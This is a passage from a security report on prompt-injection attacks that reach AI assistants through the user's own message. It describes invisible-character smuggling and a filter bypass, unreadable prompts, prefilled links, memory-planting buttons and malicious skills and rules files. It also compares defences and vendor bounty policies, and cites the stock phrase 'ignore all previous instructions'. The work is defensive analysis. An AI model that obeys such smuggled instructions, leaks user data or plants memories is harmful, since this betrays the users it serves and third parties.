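| Case | By channel | By author | By knowledge | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Invisible characters | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Depends on the hidden request |
| Unreadable prompts | Direct | Indirect | Usually indirect | Indirect |
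| Prefilled links | Direct, sometimes followed by indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Unclear for an employer's data |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Direct | Indirect | Unclear if the user read the prompt | Unclear |
| Custom assistants | Neither | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Skills | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Usually indirect |
| Rules files | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Unclear |

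### Channel, and the argument for "direct injection"

The best reason to call these attacks direct is that the label describes what the model receives. The stranger's instruction is inside Maria's message, and an assistant has much more reason to obey an instruction there than in a web page. An engineer who thinks of Maria's case as indirect injection might check web pages and emails for instructions but not the input box.

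Channel is also the only one of the four properties that software can easily record. An assistant can record whether text came from the input box, a file or a website. It usually can't find out who wrote the text or what the user understood, and the harm may not have happened yet when it reads the text.

However, sorting by channel can separate attacks that are nearly identical. If Maria uploads a document with a hidden instruction, as in the tests by Lian and colleagues, the attack is indirect. It becomes direct if she copies the document's full text and pastes it into the chat, although the author, the instruction and the victim are the same.

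The label can also change partway through an attack. Reprompt began with instructions in the user's message and continued with instructions from the attacker's server. Greshake and colleagues had described this approach in 2023, in which a small injection makes the model fetch a larger one.

Custom assistants don't fit either category. The stranger's instructions come before the user's first message and have a developer's authority. They aren't part of the user's message or the material the assistant reads for the user.

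### Author and victim, and the argument for "indirect injection"

People who prefer "indirect injection" can point out that a third party wrote the instructions and the user is the victim. Fu and colleagues distinguish their unreadable prompts from jailbreaks because their attacker targets a "benign user", while in a jailbreak the user is malicious. They consider their attack similar to prompt injection in its aims and in how the prompt reaches the victim, even though Alice pastes it herself.

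This label distinguishes Maria from someone trying to misuse the assistant. It also groups her with the person whose assistant reads a malicious email, and both need protection from a stranger's text.

But authorship alone doesn't show who the attacker is. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum to get instructions for a weapon is also using a stranger's text, but deliberately. A colleague's useful prompt also comes from a third party, and it isn't an attack. Because all the user-delivered attacks have a third-party author, this rule can't distinguish between them.

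Sorting attacks by who is harmed works better for the forum example but is harder in other cases, because the harm can fall on people other than the user. The malicious rules file mainly endangers visitors to the programmer's website. SearchLeak could have exposed a company's plans through an employee who had nothing personal to lose. The letssendit skill might have cost outside investors money as well as the people who installed it. Vassilev and colleagues write only that the primary user is the one harmed "in many cases".

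The harm can also be hard to identify. If an assistant recommends a good pressure cooker because of a planted note, Maria may have lost nothing, while a competing shop has lost a sale. A student caught by the homework tool is worse off, but few people would call the teacher an attacker.

### Knowledge, and the argument for "social engineering"

Calling an attack social engineering puts the emphasis on the attacker's need to deceive a person. In Anthropic's internal test, the prompt that leaked an employee's login keys looked to Claude like a request from its user. On this view, the important failure came earlier, when the employee trusted the email. Fu and colleagues also write that attackers could "socially engineer" people into using an unreadable prompt by lying about what it does.

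Social engineering is a good label for a fake offer or a skill with a fake prerequisite. It fits Samoilenko's attack less well, because the user is mistaken about what they are pasting but no one talked them into pasting it.

"Social engineering" also leaves out the model's part in the attack. A criminal who tricks someone into running a harmful command has to fool only that person, because the computer will execute it. In a user-delivered attack, the model also has to follow the instructions. When users unsuspectingly pasted assignments containing invisible instructions, Claude Opus 5 warned them and the attacks failed.

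What the user knew is still the most useful of the four properties for telling a victim from an accomplice. It distinguishes Maria from the person with the jailbreak, even if both pasted a stranger's text. But a user may know only part of what a prompt does. Check Point Research imagined an attacker who presents a malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. The user who tries it means to get around the company's restrictions, but is also a victim because they don't mean to give away their data.

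A visitor who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button might even read the request to remember the site and send it anyway, without considering how it could affect later answers. The company that runs the assistant would find it hard to tell what happened, because its records show the message but not what the user understood.

No single rule works for all the cases. A more informative description would state both the channel and the user's role, for example "a third party's instructions, which the user unknowingly delivered in their own message". This is clumsier than "direct" or "indirect", but it shows an engineer where to look and makes clear that the user isn't the attacker.

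### Microsoft's two labels for one click

Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* classifies the promotional buttons under two headings. It lists them under "User Execution: Malicious Link", from MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' methods, because the user clicks a button that opens the assistant. It also lists them under "LLM Prompt Injection", from ATLAS, because the prompt contains instructions to change the assistant's memory. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the injection is direct or indirect.

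The two headings describe different steps. A security team looking only for malicious links would check who sent them and who clicked, while one looking only for prompt injection would check what the assistant received. Using both headings makes it easier to connect the click with the saved note.

Microsoft is less consistent about deception. It lists three ways to plant a false memory: malicious links, prompts embedded in documents or web pages, and "social engineering", meaning tricking users into pasting a prompt. But links can deceive users too, as when a button offers a summary and also carries an instruction to remember a company. Microsoft calls the helpful appearance of these buttons "deceptive packaging". The difference between its first and third categories is whether the user clicks a link or pastes a prompt.

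The word "malicious" is also debatable here, since Microsoft found that every button came from a real business. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that shows people advertising they never agreed to. That comparison may describe the businesses' aims better than either formal heading.

### Half a click

Security researchers often describe an attack by how many clicks it needs from the victim. A "zero-click" attack needs none and is generally more alarming. Nassi and colleagues found this measure hard to apply to assistants.

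Researchers put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and emails, then waited for the user to ask Gemini about upcoming meetings or new messages. In one demonstration, the user asked about their meetings, and when they thanked Gemini for the answer, it opened the windows in their apartment. The attack could count as one-click because the victim has to do something, or as zero-click because people check their meetings and emails several times a day anyway. The researchers saw merit in both views and called it "1/2-click".

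The choice of label can affect how serious an attack looks, which may be why SearchLeak received two different severity scores. Nassi and colleagues calculate an attack's likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Five concern the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunities, knowledge of the target and preparation time. The sixth is higher when the user has to do less. An average of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely". The first five scores for the calendar attacks add up to 13, so the attacks reach that rating only if the sixth score is 2 or 3.

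| What the attack needs from the user | Sixth score | Average | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.67 | Very likely |
| A frequent action, such as asking about meetings | 2 | 2.50 | Very likely |
| A less common action | 1 | 2.33 | Likely |
| Extensive involvement, such as typing in personal details | 0 | 2.17 | Likely |

The dispute over whether these attacks require zero clicks or half a click therefore does not change their category. Treating the user's action as uncommon would change it, and for an attack that steals emails or passwords, it would lower the overall risk from "critical" to "very high".

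On this scale, a malicious prompt on a public website could be as likely as a calendar attack. Pasting a stranger's prompt is presumably less common than asking about meetings, which subtracts a point. But the attacker doesn't need the victim's email address, which adds one. If the other scores stay the same, the average is again 2.50.

This result shows a weakness of averaging. The user's action makes up only a sixth of the score, yet a user-delivered attack can't happen without it. An attack with top scores for everything else would count as "very likely" even if it needed so much help that almost no user would provide it.

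### What depends on the label

To defend against direct injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies monitor for it and consider banning users whose intentions appear malicious. This makes sense for jailbreaks. But if Maria's assistant tries to send her data to a strange server, her account may look suspicious, while the site's owner might not have an account to ban.

They also suggest putting tags around the user's input so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. The tags don't separate Maria's words from the stranger's, because both are inside the same pair. Defences against indirect injection also miss the stranger's words if they check only material that the assistant fetches, because those words arrive in Maria's input.

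Researchers typically test robustness to jailbreaks by checking whether a model refuses a forbidden request, and robustness to indirect injection by checking whether it ignores a command in a web page, email or other outside material. A pasted attack fits neither test well, because the request may be for something the assistant does every day, and it arrives in the same place as the user's real requests. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still be easy to attack through its user.

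The label also influences which part of the attack researchers measure. The chance that an attack works on someone who comes across it is roughly

P(success) = P(the user delivers it) × P(the assistant carries it out, once delivered)

Studies of prompt injection usually estimate the second factor, how often a prompt works once it is delivered, while studies of social engineering usually estimate the first, how often people do what the attacker asks. Fu and colleagues ran Alice's prompt on LeChat in every test conversation, so their high success rates apply only once a user has pasted it. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred people who saw such a prompt pasted it, even a prompt that always worked would succeed with only 1% of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would paste an unreadable prompt. The best available numbers measure how vulnerable assistants are after delivery,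 so they are little guide to how many users would be affected.

Labels can also affect incident counts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would not be in OWASP's top ten if the ranking depended only on recorded incidents. OWASP says security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Classification may also keep the count low, because an investigator could reasonably record a malicious skill as malware and a prefilled link as phishing rather than prompt injection.

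The label on an attack can affect whether a company accepts a report of it. A researcher who reports prompt injection can refer to an established type of software flaw. Singh and colleagues match it to an entry in CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, but find no equivalent for their category of manipulated content and social engineering, which they say comes from what models generate and not from classic programming flaws. That category mainly concerns misleading output, but companies can similarly object to a report about a misled user by saying that the software has no flaw to fix. GitHub and the makers of Cursor initially responded in this way when they told Pillar Security that users were responsible for reviewing rules files. The label can also determine whether a report qualifies for a reward, since some companies' reward rules treat prompt injection and social engineering differently.

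## What stops these attacks, and where each defence fails

A stranger's instruction has to enter the assistant, get past the model's training and then cause an action, such as a request to the stranger's server. Companies can defend each of these points, and users can watch for signs of an attack. No single defence would have stopped all six cases.

### Removing invisible characters

An assistant can delete tag characters before the text reaches the model. Aiersilan and colleagues say this can take a single line of code, and they think OpenAI already does it in ChatGPT.

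AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains how a simple filter can fail. The programming language Java stores each tag character as two halves. If an attacker puts one pair of halves inside another, the filter deletes the inner pair, and the outer halves come together to form a new tag character. In the same way, deleting "cat" from "ccatat" leaves "cat". AWS recommends a more thorough procedure:

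1. Delete every tag character, and every half that has no partner.
2. Compare the result with the previous version.
3. If anything has changed, start again from the first step.

In Python, one pass is enough because Python doesn't join the halves. AWS still deletes stray halves there, since some models can join neighbouring halves themselves.

After this filtering, the model receives a plain black flag in place of the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. AWS considers that a minor loss. A more careful filter could leave the exact sequences for those three flags alone, as Microsoft did in its email detector, without letting an attacker spell out an instruction.

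Other invisible characters are harder to filter. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character (one that takes up no space on the screen) would damage Indic scripts and some emoji. He suggests looking instead for the patterns that hidden codes produce. These can be easy to spot, since a two-word instruction in his binary code took 96 invisible characters in a row.

Microsoft's email protection can take a picture of a message and read the text from it, so that its analysis covers what the recipient sees. A chatbot could in principle compare pasted text with a picture of that text and tell the user about any difference, whereas silently deleting hidden text leaves the user unaware of it.

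On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommends filtering the model's replies as well as the prompts, because models can also write hidden text. AWS describes a service that filters both, but it blocks the whole message instead of removing the hidden text, so it would also block a harmless message containing a Welsh flag emoji.

Filtering would have stopped Goodside's hidden request for a picture, and also the Rules File Backdoor if the filter covered project files and the characters the attack used. It doesn't stop instructions in ordinary text, such as Samoilenko's added prompt and the request in a "Summarize with AI" button.

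### Marking pasted text as pasted

A web page can detect when the user pastes something, so an assistant could label pasted text before the model receives it. Maria's request for a shopping list would arrive as her own words, and the recipe she pasted would be marked as material from somewhere else.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives a good reason to have the surrounding software label where each piece of text comes from. An attacker can write anything inside the text, including a claim to be the user or the company, but can't control the labels the software adds. In the paper's tests of agents, models judged such claims unreliably.

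The best evidence that a label could help with pasted text comes from Aiersilan and colleagues. In August 2026 they tested wording that a student could type around an assignment containing invisible instructions. They used two assignments and three models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash).

| What the student did | Trials in which the models obeyed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
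| Pasted the assignment with no precaution | 18 of 18 |
| Told the model to ignore injected instructions | 2 of 17 |
| Marked off the assignment and declared it to be data | 1 of 16 |
| Had the model restate the assignment, then pasted the restatement into a new chat | 0 of 18 |

Software could label all pasted text automatically, so the user wouldn't need to suspect anything. The numbers are small, though, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of automatic labels in a consumer assistant.

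The model may also give the label too little weight. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label to work out who is speaking, so they may still mistake a stranger who writes like a user for a real one.

Labels don't help when the user wants the model to follow the pasted text. Alice pasted a prompt because she wanted the assistant to run it. If the assistant treated the prompt only as data, it wouldn't help with her cover letter, and she would probably tell it to go ahead. She would then have deliberately authorised the stranger's instructions, still without knowing what they do.

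Marking would probably have stopped many attacks like Samoilenko's and some that use invisible text, but not those that use unreadable prompts. A company could also mark prompts that come from links, since its software can detect when a prompt came from a web address. A model given this information could decline to save a memory when the request came from a cookware shop's button.

### Making linked prompts wait

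If an assistant always waits for the user to press Enter before running a prompt from a link, the one-click versions of Reprompt, SearchLeak and RovoBlast no longer work. This protects users only if the input box shows everything the model will receive, including normally invisible characters, which the input box on Claude's website didn't always do. The assistant's developer also has to block every other way to run a prompt automatically, such as the undocumented setting that made CoSnitch possible.

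Even a perfect pause would do little about the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because visitors may read the prompt and not object to it. If the assistant asked separately about the memory, such as whether to save this shop as a trusted source, the second request would be much harder to miss.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to prioritise instructions according to their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini.

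1. A message with high priority sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN.
2. A second model writes a message with lower priority that tries to get the rule broken. It tries out different versions and revises them based on the results.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers, and a short program checks whether it kept to the rule.
4. Training rewards answers that did.

Training raised the share of answers that respected the higher-priority instruction from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of general chat quality.

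This is a real improvement, but it addresses conflicts between roles, and a user-delivered attack often creates no such conflict. The ranking that Guo and colleagues use makes this clear. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers allowed by the instructions of role i, counting down from the system to the developer, the user and finally the tools. At each step,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one answer is in both sets

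Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model follows a lower role's instructions when they are compatible with the instructions of every role above it, and ignores them otherwise. Suppose Maria's message contains her request for a shopping list and the stranger's request for a picture with her appointment in its web address. If the model takes both requests as hers, only an answer that fulfils both will satisfy the user's instructions. The system's and developer's instructions don't rule out such an answer, so the ranking requires the model to give one.

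*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which each message has a single privilege level and can contain both instructions and data, depending on the context. That describes Maria's message well, but the model still has to work out where her instructions end and the data begins, without help from the privilege level.

Instructions from a higher role can limit the damage. The company's instructions outrank anything in Maria's message, whoever wrote it, so the company can use them to forbid putting private information into web addresses. But it has to foresee the danger and word the rule so that it doesn't block legitimate uses.

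The instruction hierarchy can work against the user of a custom assistant. The configuration written by a stranger counts as developer instructions, which rank above the user's and below only the company's rules. Training a model to respect the hierarchy could therefore make it follow a malicious configuration more reliably.

### The rule that quoted text has no authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tries to deal with mixed messages by denying authority to quoted text, attached files, tool outputs, text in certain data formats, and text in blocks that a developer has labelled as untrusted. Mowshowitz considers the October 2026 version "philosophically and practically similar" to the 2025 one.

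The rule would protect Maria if she put quotation marks around the recipe. Few people do this when they paste something, and a victim who doesn't know about the stranger's instruction has no particular reason to. OpenAI warns developers that without such formatting, models can find it "extremely difficult" to tell malicious instructions from the developer's. It must often be just as hard for models to tell malicious instructions from the user's.

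For unmarked text, the model has to guess the boundaries and ask when in doubt. OpenAI considers asking especially important when the user may not have noticed the instructions, for example because the message is long, or when following them could have irreversible effects. A careful model could therefore catch a request to forward someone's mail but might see no reason to question a small picture.

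Another rule in the same document could help the attacker. When two messages have equal authority and contradict each other, the later one prevails. Maria might begin the chat by telling the assistant not to open any websites, then later paste a text containing an instruction to open one. If the model mistook that instruction for hers, it could treat it as replacing her earlier one.

Skills and rules files pose a different problem, because users want their agents to follow them. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions that have nothing to do with the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended, and ask about those that could do serious harm. The Rules File Backdoor could get past this judgement, because it presented the attacker's script as a security requirement.

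### How models handle a stranger's text in the user's message

Few published tests put an attacker's instructions in the user's own turn, and their results vary widely. Anthropic's internal test in February 2026 is the most worrying, because Claude Code nearly always obeyed a request that was both harmful and readable. In the homework tests that summer, Gemini and Grok followed invisible instructions, while Claude Opus 5 exposed them. Deliberately hidden text may be easier for a model to recognise as suspicious.

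In his trivia questions, Graves worded some of the hidden instructions neutrally and began others with an order to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase many attacks use.

| Model | Followed neutral wording | Followed attack wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 59.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 followed the attack wording less often than the neutral wording, even though Graves always included decoding hints with the attack wording. His averages suggest that the neutral group also includes runs without hints, in which the models rarely obeyed. The attack wording therefore probably reduced these two models' compliance by more than the measured difference. For the same reason, Sonnet's higher rate with the attack wording may come from the hints rather than the wording.

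Recognising a famous phrase helps against careless attackers, but it wouldn't have stopped the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted, which looked like a list of steps in a routine task.

### Blocking the ways out

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and try to stop private data from leaving when it does. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two ways Gemini does this. Gemini doesn't display images from outside servers, and it checks links against Google's list of dangerous websites and replaces suspicious ones with a removal notice.

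Google designed these measures for indirect injection, but blocking external images works just as well when the user pastes the payload. The browser doesn't load the image, whoever seemed to have given the instruction. Blocking them would have stopped Samoilenko's attack, Alice's prompt and the hidden image in Rehberger's tic-tac-toe game.

Blocking the ways data can leave the assistant fails if the company misses even one. Schwartzman had ChatGPT open addresses he had written out in advance, SearchLeak sent its data through Bing, and Check Point Research used domain name lookups. A list of dangerous websites may also miss a server that an attacker set up that morning.

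Blocking the ways data can leave doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need to get data out. A shop that wants an assistant to recommend its pressure cookers only needs the assistant to save a note. Google's measures in the chat window also wouldn't restrain a skill's own program, which can contact a server directly from the user's computer.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

An assistant without access to a mailbox can't leak the mail in it. CoSnitch was more dangerous to people who had connected Gmail and Google Drive to Copilot than to those who hadn't. Disconnecting rarely used services is therefore sensible, and it works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

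The 2025 Model Spec extends this with a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between user and assistant about a task. The agreement can specify which tools the assistant may use, how much it may spend and when it has to stop. If Maria's assistant had agreed only to write a shopping list, an instruction to search her mail would fall outside the scope, even if it appeared to come from her.

A limit on the assistant's scope is dependable only if the surrounding software enforces it. A model left to enforce its own scope might accept a pasted sentence that widens it, since the user is allowed to widen it.

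Limits on what an assistant can read and do are also least practical for the most useful assistants. Companies pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot to search their employees' mail and files. Disconnecting these would have prevented SearchLeak, but it would also have defeated the product's purpose. A general agent that reads mail, browses the web and sends messages has everything an attacker needs, and its owner may use all three abilities every day.

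### Asking before acting

Gemini asks for confirmation before certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. OpenAI wants its models to check with the user before a potentially harmful step if it's unclear where an instruction came from. It also wants them to prefer steps that are easy to undo. For instance, when a user asks for help clearing out old advertising emails, the assistant can offer to archive them instead of deleting them.

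Asking users to confirm actions more often doesn't always make them safer. OpenAI notes that frequent confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate" users to approving everything. They may then approve a harmful action because the request looks like the harmless ones before it.

Rehberger's objection about invisible text is more basic, because the person who gives the approval can end up spreading the attack. Suppose Maria's assistant offers to send the recipe to her sister and shows her the text first. Maria reads it, finds nothing wrong and approves. The invisible instructions are sent too, and the attack is now more convincing because it comes from someone her sister trusts.

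A better approval screen would show hidden characters and state what is about to happen, including the recipient, the complete web address or the amount of money. The software that carries out the action should produce this description, because a model under a stranger's influence might leave something out. One of the malicious skills contained an instruction telling the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions, but this would have no effect on an approval that the software requires.

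Asking users to confirm the assistant's actions could have stopped the skill that secretly added a recipient to outgoing emails, if the confirmation screen had listed every recipient. It wouldn't have stopped Samoilenko's attack or Alice's prompt, because chat windows load pictures automatically. It also offers little protection when the user believes the task is legitimate. The employee who pasted the prompt into Claude Code might well have approved each step.

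### Checking the saved memory

The notes planted by the promotional buttons take effect weeks after the click, so users have a chance to find them first. They are easier to find in a list of saved notes than in a summary like ChatGPT's current one.

An assistant could help by recording where each note came from. "Trusts this shop for kitchen equipment" looks like something Maria might have said. If the note also showed that it came from a button on the shop's website, she would have reason to doubt it.

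Users can check the assistant's memory only after it has saved something, and they have to remember to do it. A notice at the time of saving would alert them sooner, but they could learn to ignore it.

### Advice and warnings

Security companies often tell users to read prompts before sending them and to hover over links before clicking. This advice is easy to give and sometimes works. Anyone who read the text in ChatGPT's input box could have spotted Samoilenko's added prompt.

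Users can't follow the advice for several of the other attacks. They can't read invisible text, and they normally can't read a custom assistant's instructions. Hovering over a malicious Copilot link shows a genuine Microsoft address, and phone users usually can't hover. A skill's files may be readable, but someone who installs a skill to save time is unlikely to study them first.

The evidence is better for warnings that appear at the moment of danger. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, so the type and design of a warning matter a great deal.

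Those warnings interrupted people because the browser had detected a specific problem. Advice to read every prompt has no such trigger, and users have to follow it while trying to get something else done. The browser results therefore support messages like Claude Opus 5's warning about hidden instructions. Google's Gemini similarly displays a notice and a link to more information when it withholds a response because of suspicious content in a file. No comparable study of warnings in AI assistants seems to exist.

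A warning can only follow detection, however. An assistant that takes a stranger's instruction for the user's has nothing to warn about.

### Which defence works against which attack

The table shows how much each defence would have helped against the documented attacks, assuming it worked as intended. "Partly" means the defence would have stopped some versions of the attack or reduced the harm.

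| Defence | Copied text | Invisible characters | Unreadable prompts | Prefilled links | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Custom assistants, skills and rules files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing invisible characters | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only hidden text in files |
| Marking text as pasted or linked | Probably | Probably | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Making linked prompts wait | No | No | No | Yes, if the user reads the whole prompt | Rarely | No |
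| Ranking instructions by source | Unreliable | Unreliable | No | Only where a company rule forbids the action | No | Partly, but it can favour a malicious custom assistant |
| Blocking outside pictures and unknown addresses | Mostly | No, for the requests tested | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limiting connected accounts | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Asking before risky actions | No | Rarely | No | Partly | Only if it covers saving memories | Partly |
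| Checking the saved memory | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, afterwards | Rarely |
| Reading before sending or installing | Yes | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

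## Who is responsible: the author of the text, the company or the user

When a researcher reports a user-delivered attack, the company that runs the assistant must decide whether its product is at fault. Companies have reached opposite decisions about similar attacks, and several have changed their products after rejecting a report.

### How companies have answered

Google took no action on FireTail's 2025 report about invisible characters in Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". TechRadar, in *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, took this to mean that the end user is responsible.

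FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, disagreed, arguing that removing a social engineering risk does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. He suggested that organisations consider switching off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar until Google fixes the problem.

Google's second claim is true only in a narrow sense. If Gemini deleted tag characters, people would be just as easy to fool, but this trick would stop working. BGR contrasts Google's answer with the view of Amazon's security engineers, who call such protections "fundamental components" of critical AI applications.

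Microsoft treated one-click links to Copilot as flaws in its own product. It patched all three attacks that Varonis reported and gave SearchLeak and CoSnitch CVE numbers. These attacks also depended on tricking someone into clicking, so Microsoft could have made the same argument as Google. One likely reason it didn't is that Varonis had shown a link stealing data from people's email, while FireTail had mostly shown Gemini repeating false information.

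Cursor took longer than Google to give a similar answer. Karliner reported the Rules File Backdoor to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk. Pillar Security sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, but Cursor maintained that its product had no vulnerability. GitHub received the report on 12 March and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

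In its answer, GitHub relied on users to check something its own website didn't show them. Karliner points out that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where programmers review changes before approving them. GitHub added its warning about hidden text seven weeks later.

| Attack | Company's first answer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters in Gemini | Social engineering | Newer Gemini models still obeyed them in August 2026 |
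| Rules file in Cursor | The user's responsibility | No fix reported |
| Rules file in GitHub Copilot | The user's responsibility | GitHub added a warning on its website |
| Schwartzman's pasted text in ChatGPT | "Non applicable" | OpenAI later tightened its rules on web addresses |
| Rehberger's tic-tac-toe GPT | "Not Applicable" | OpenAI began checking image addresses a month later |
| Links that ran in Comet | "Not Applicable" | No fix reported |
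| Unreadable prompt in LeChat | Medium severity | Mistral blocked outside images within four days |
| Links that ran in Copilot | Accepted | Microsoft patched all three attacks |
| Links that ran in Rovo | Accepted | Atlassian fixed the flaw and paid $6,000 |

The user's action doesn't explain why the companies responded differently. Mistral quickly fixed an attack that required the user to paste a page of gibberish, while Perplexity rejected a report of one that needed a single click. The three companies that accepted the reports each had a specific leak to fix, but so did some of the companies that didn't accept them.

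The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding injection flaws in agents but did not publicise the flaws. This silence makes it harder to hold users responsible, since they can't guard against an attack they have never heard of.

### What the bounty rules cover

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its rules show which problems a company will pay to learn about, though the company may also fix others. AI flaws are hard for these programmes to cover. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) explains that they often exploit probabilistic systems and don't fit traditional ideas of how an attack works, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

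Google's 2023 criteria came close to a rule for user-delivered attacks. Google accepted injections that were "invisible to victims" and changed the victim's account or other assets. A hidden instruction to save a false memory would have met both conditions. Samoilenko's prompt would probably have met neither, because the user could see it after pasting and it leaked data without changing anything. FireTail's calendar example was invisible, but it changed Gemini's answer rather than the user's account.

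In October 2025 Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI. Rewards now depend mainly on what an attack does, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that leak sensitive data. It also accepts reports of attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's "AI environment", which might include a planted memory.

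Google's reward program excludes direct injection and jailbreaks, but indirect injection can earn a reward if it has one of the listed effects. Whether a pasted attack can qualify therefore depends on how "direct" is defined. In its research on Gemini, Tenable counts a prompt as direct injection if an attacker persuades the user to paste it. By that definition, Google might pay for an attack that arrives by email but not for the same text pasted by the user, even if both leak the same mailbox.

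Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty only partly apply to pasted attacks. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. In a pasted attack, the session belongs to the victim and the data goes to someone else. Google's other objection, that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, applies equally to pasted prompts, since anyone can reword them.

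Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This clearly doesn't exclude user-delivered attacks, which affect other people. A second exclusion, for flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions", could rule out some of them. Clicking a link is neither extensive nor unlikely, but Microsoft could reasonably say that few people would paste an unreadable prompt. A third exclusion covers content and applications that users create, and Microsoft might apply it to a malicious custom assistant.

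A click can also reduce the reward. On the severity scale Microsoft used in November 2024, an injection that stole another user's data was "Critical" if it needed no action from the victim and "Important" if it needed one or more clicks. Under the current Copilot rules, the top reward for a flaw that discloses information is $12,000 if it is critical and $6,000 if it is important. Yet Microsoft rated SearchLeak and CoSnitch critical although both needed a click. The higher rating could be due to revisions to the scale since 2024 or to how easy the flaws were to exploit, which Microsoft also considers.

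On the same scale, an attack that only influences the model's output counted as a content issue. A "Summarize with AI" button that makes Copilot favour one shop would probably be one.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as ordinary security flaws. The programme covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful. OpenAI doesn't specify how the text has to arrive, so a pasted attack seems eligible if it works at least half the time. But OpenAI's examples are agents, such as ChatGPT's browser, so it's unclear whether an attack on an ordinary chat would qualify.

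The reliability rule makes reports easier to verify, but it can exclude attacks that would work well in practice. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the plain-English prompt produced a correct tool call in LeChat 44% of the time. OpenAI's rule would narrowly exclude that attack if it applied to LeChat, but an attacker who got 1,000 people to paste the prompt could expect it to work on about 440 of them.

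Anthropic's public rules from May 2026 exclude social engineering, including phishing, as well as jailbreaks and other problems with a model's responses. They don't mention prompt injection. The exclusion of social engineering may be aimed mainly at researchers who try to deceive Anthropic's staff, which the rules separately forbid. But the company could also apply it to an attack that uses a fake email to persuade a user to paste a prompt.

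Anthropic has changed its mind about a similar case. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Rehberger used prompt injection to make Claude upload a user's private data to his own Anthropic account, up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic first called this a "model safety issue", then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope.

Anthropic also considers users responsible for the risk of turning on one of Claude Code's modes. In that mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files.

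None of the four sets of rules deals explicitly with text that a victim pastes, so the entries below are inferences from the wording.

| Attack | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text leaks data | Probably excluded as direct injection | Eligible unless pasting it is "unlikely" | Eligible if reliable and the assistant counts as an agent | Unclear |
| Invisible pasted text leaks data | Unclear | Probably eligible | As above | Unclear |
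| Link runs a prompt that leaks data | Probably eligible | Eligible | As above | Probably eligible |
| Button plants a recommendation | Possibly eligible | Probably a content issue | Only if the harm is plausible and material | Probably a content issue |

### The comparison with self-XSS

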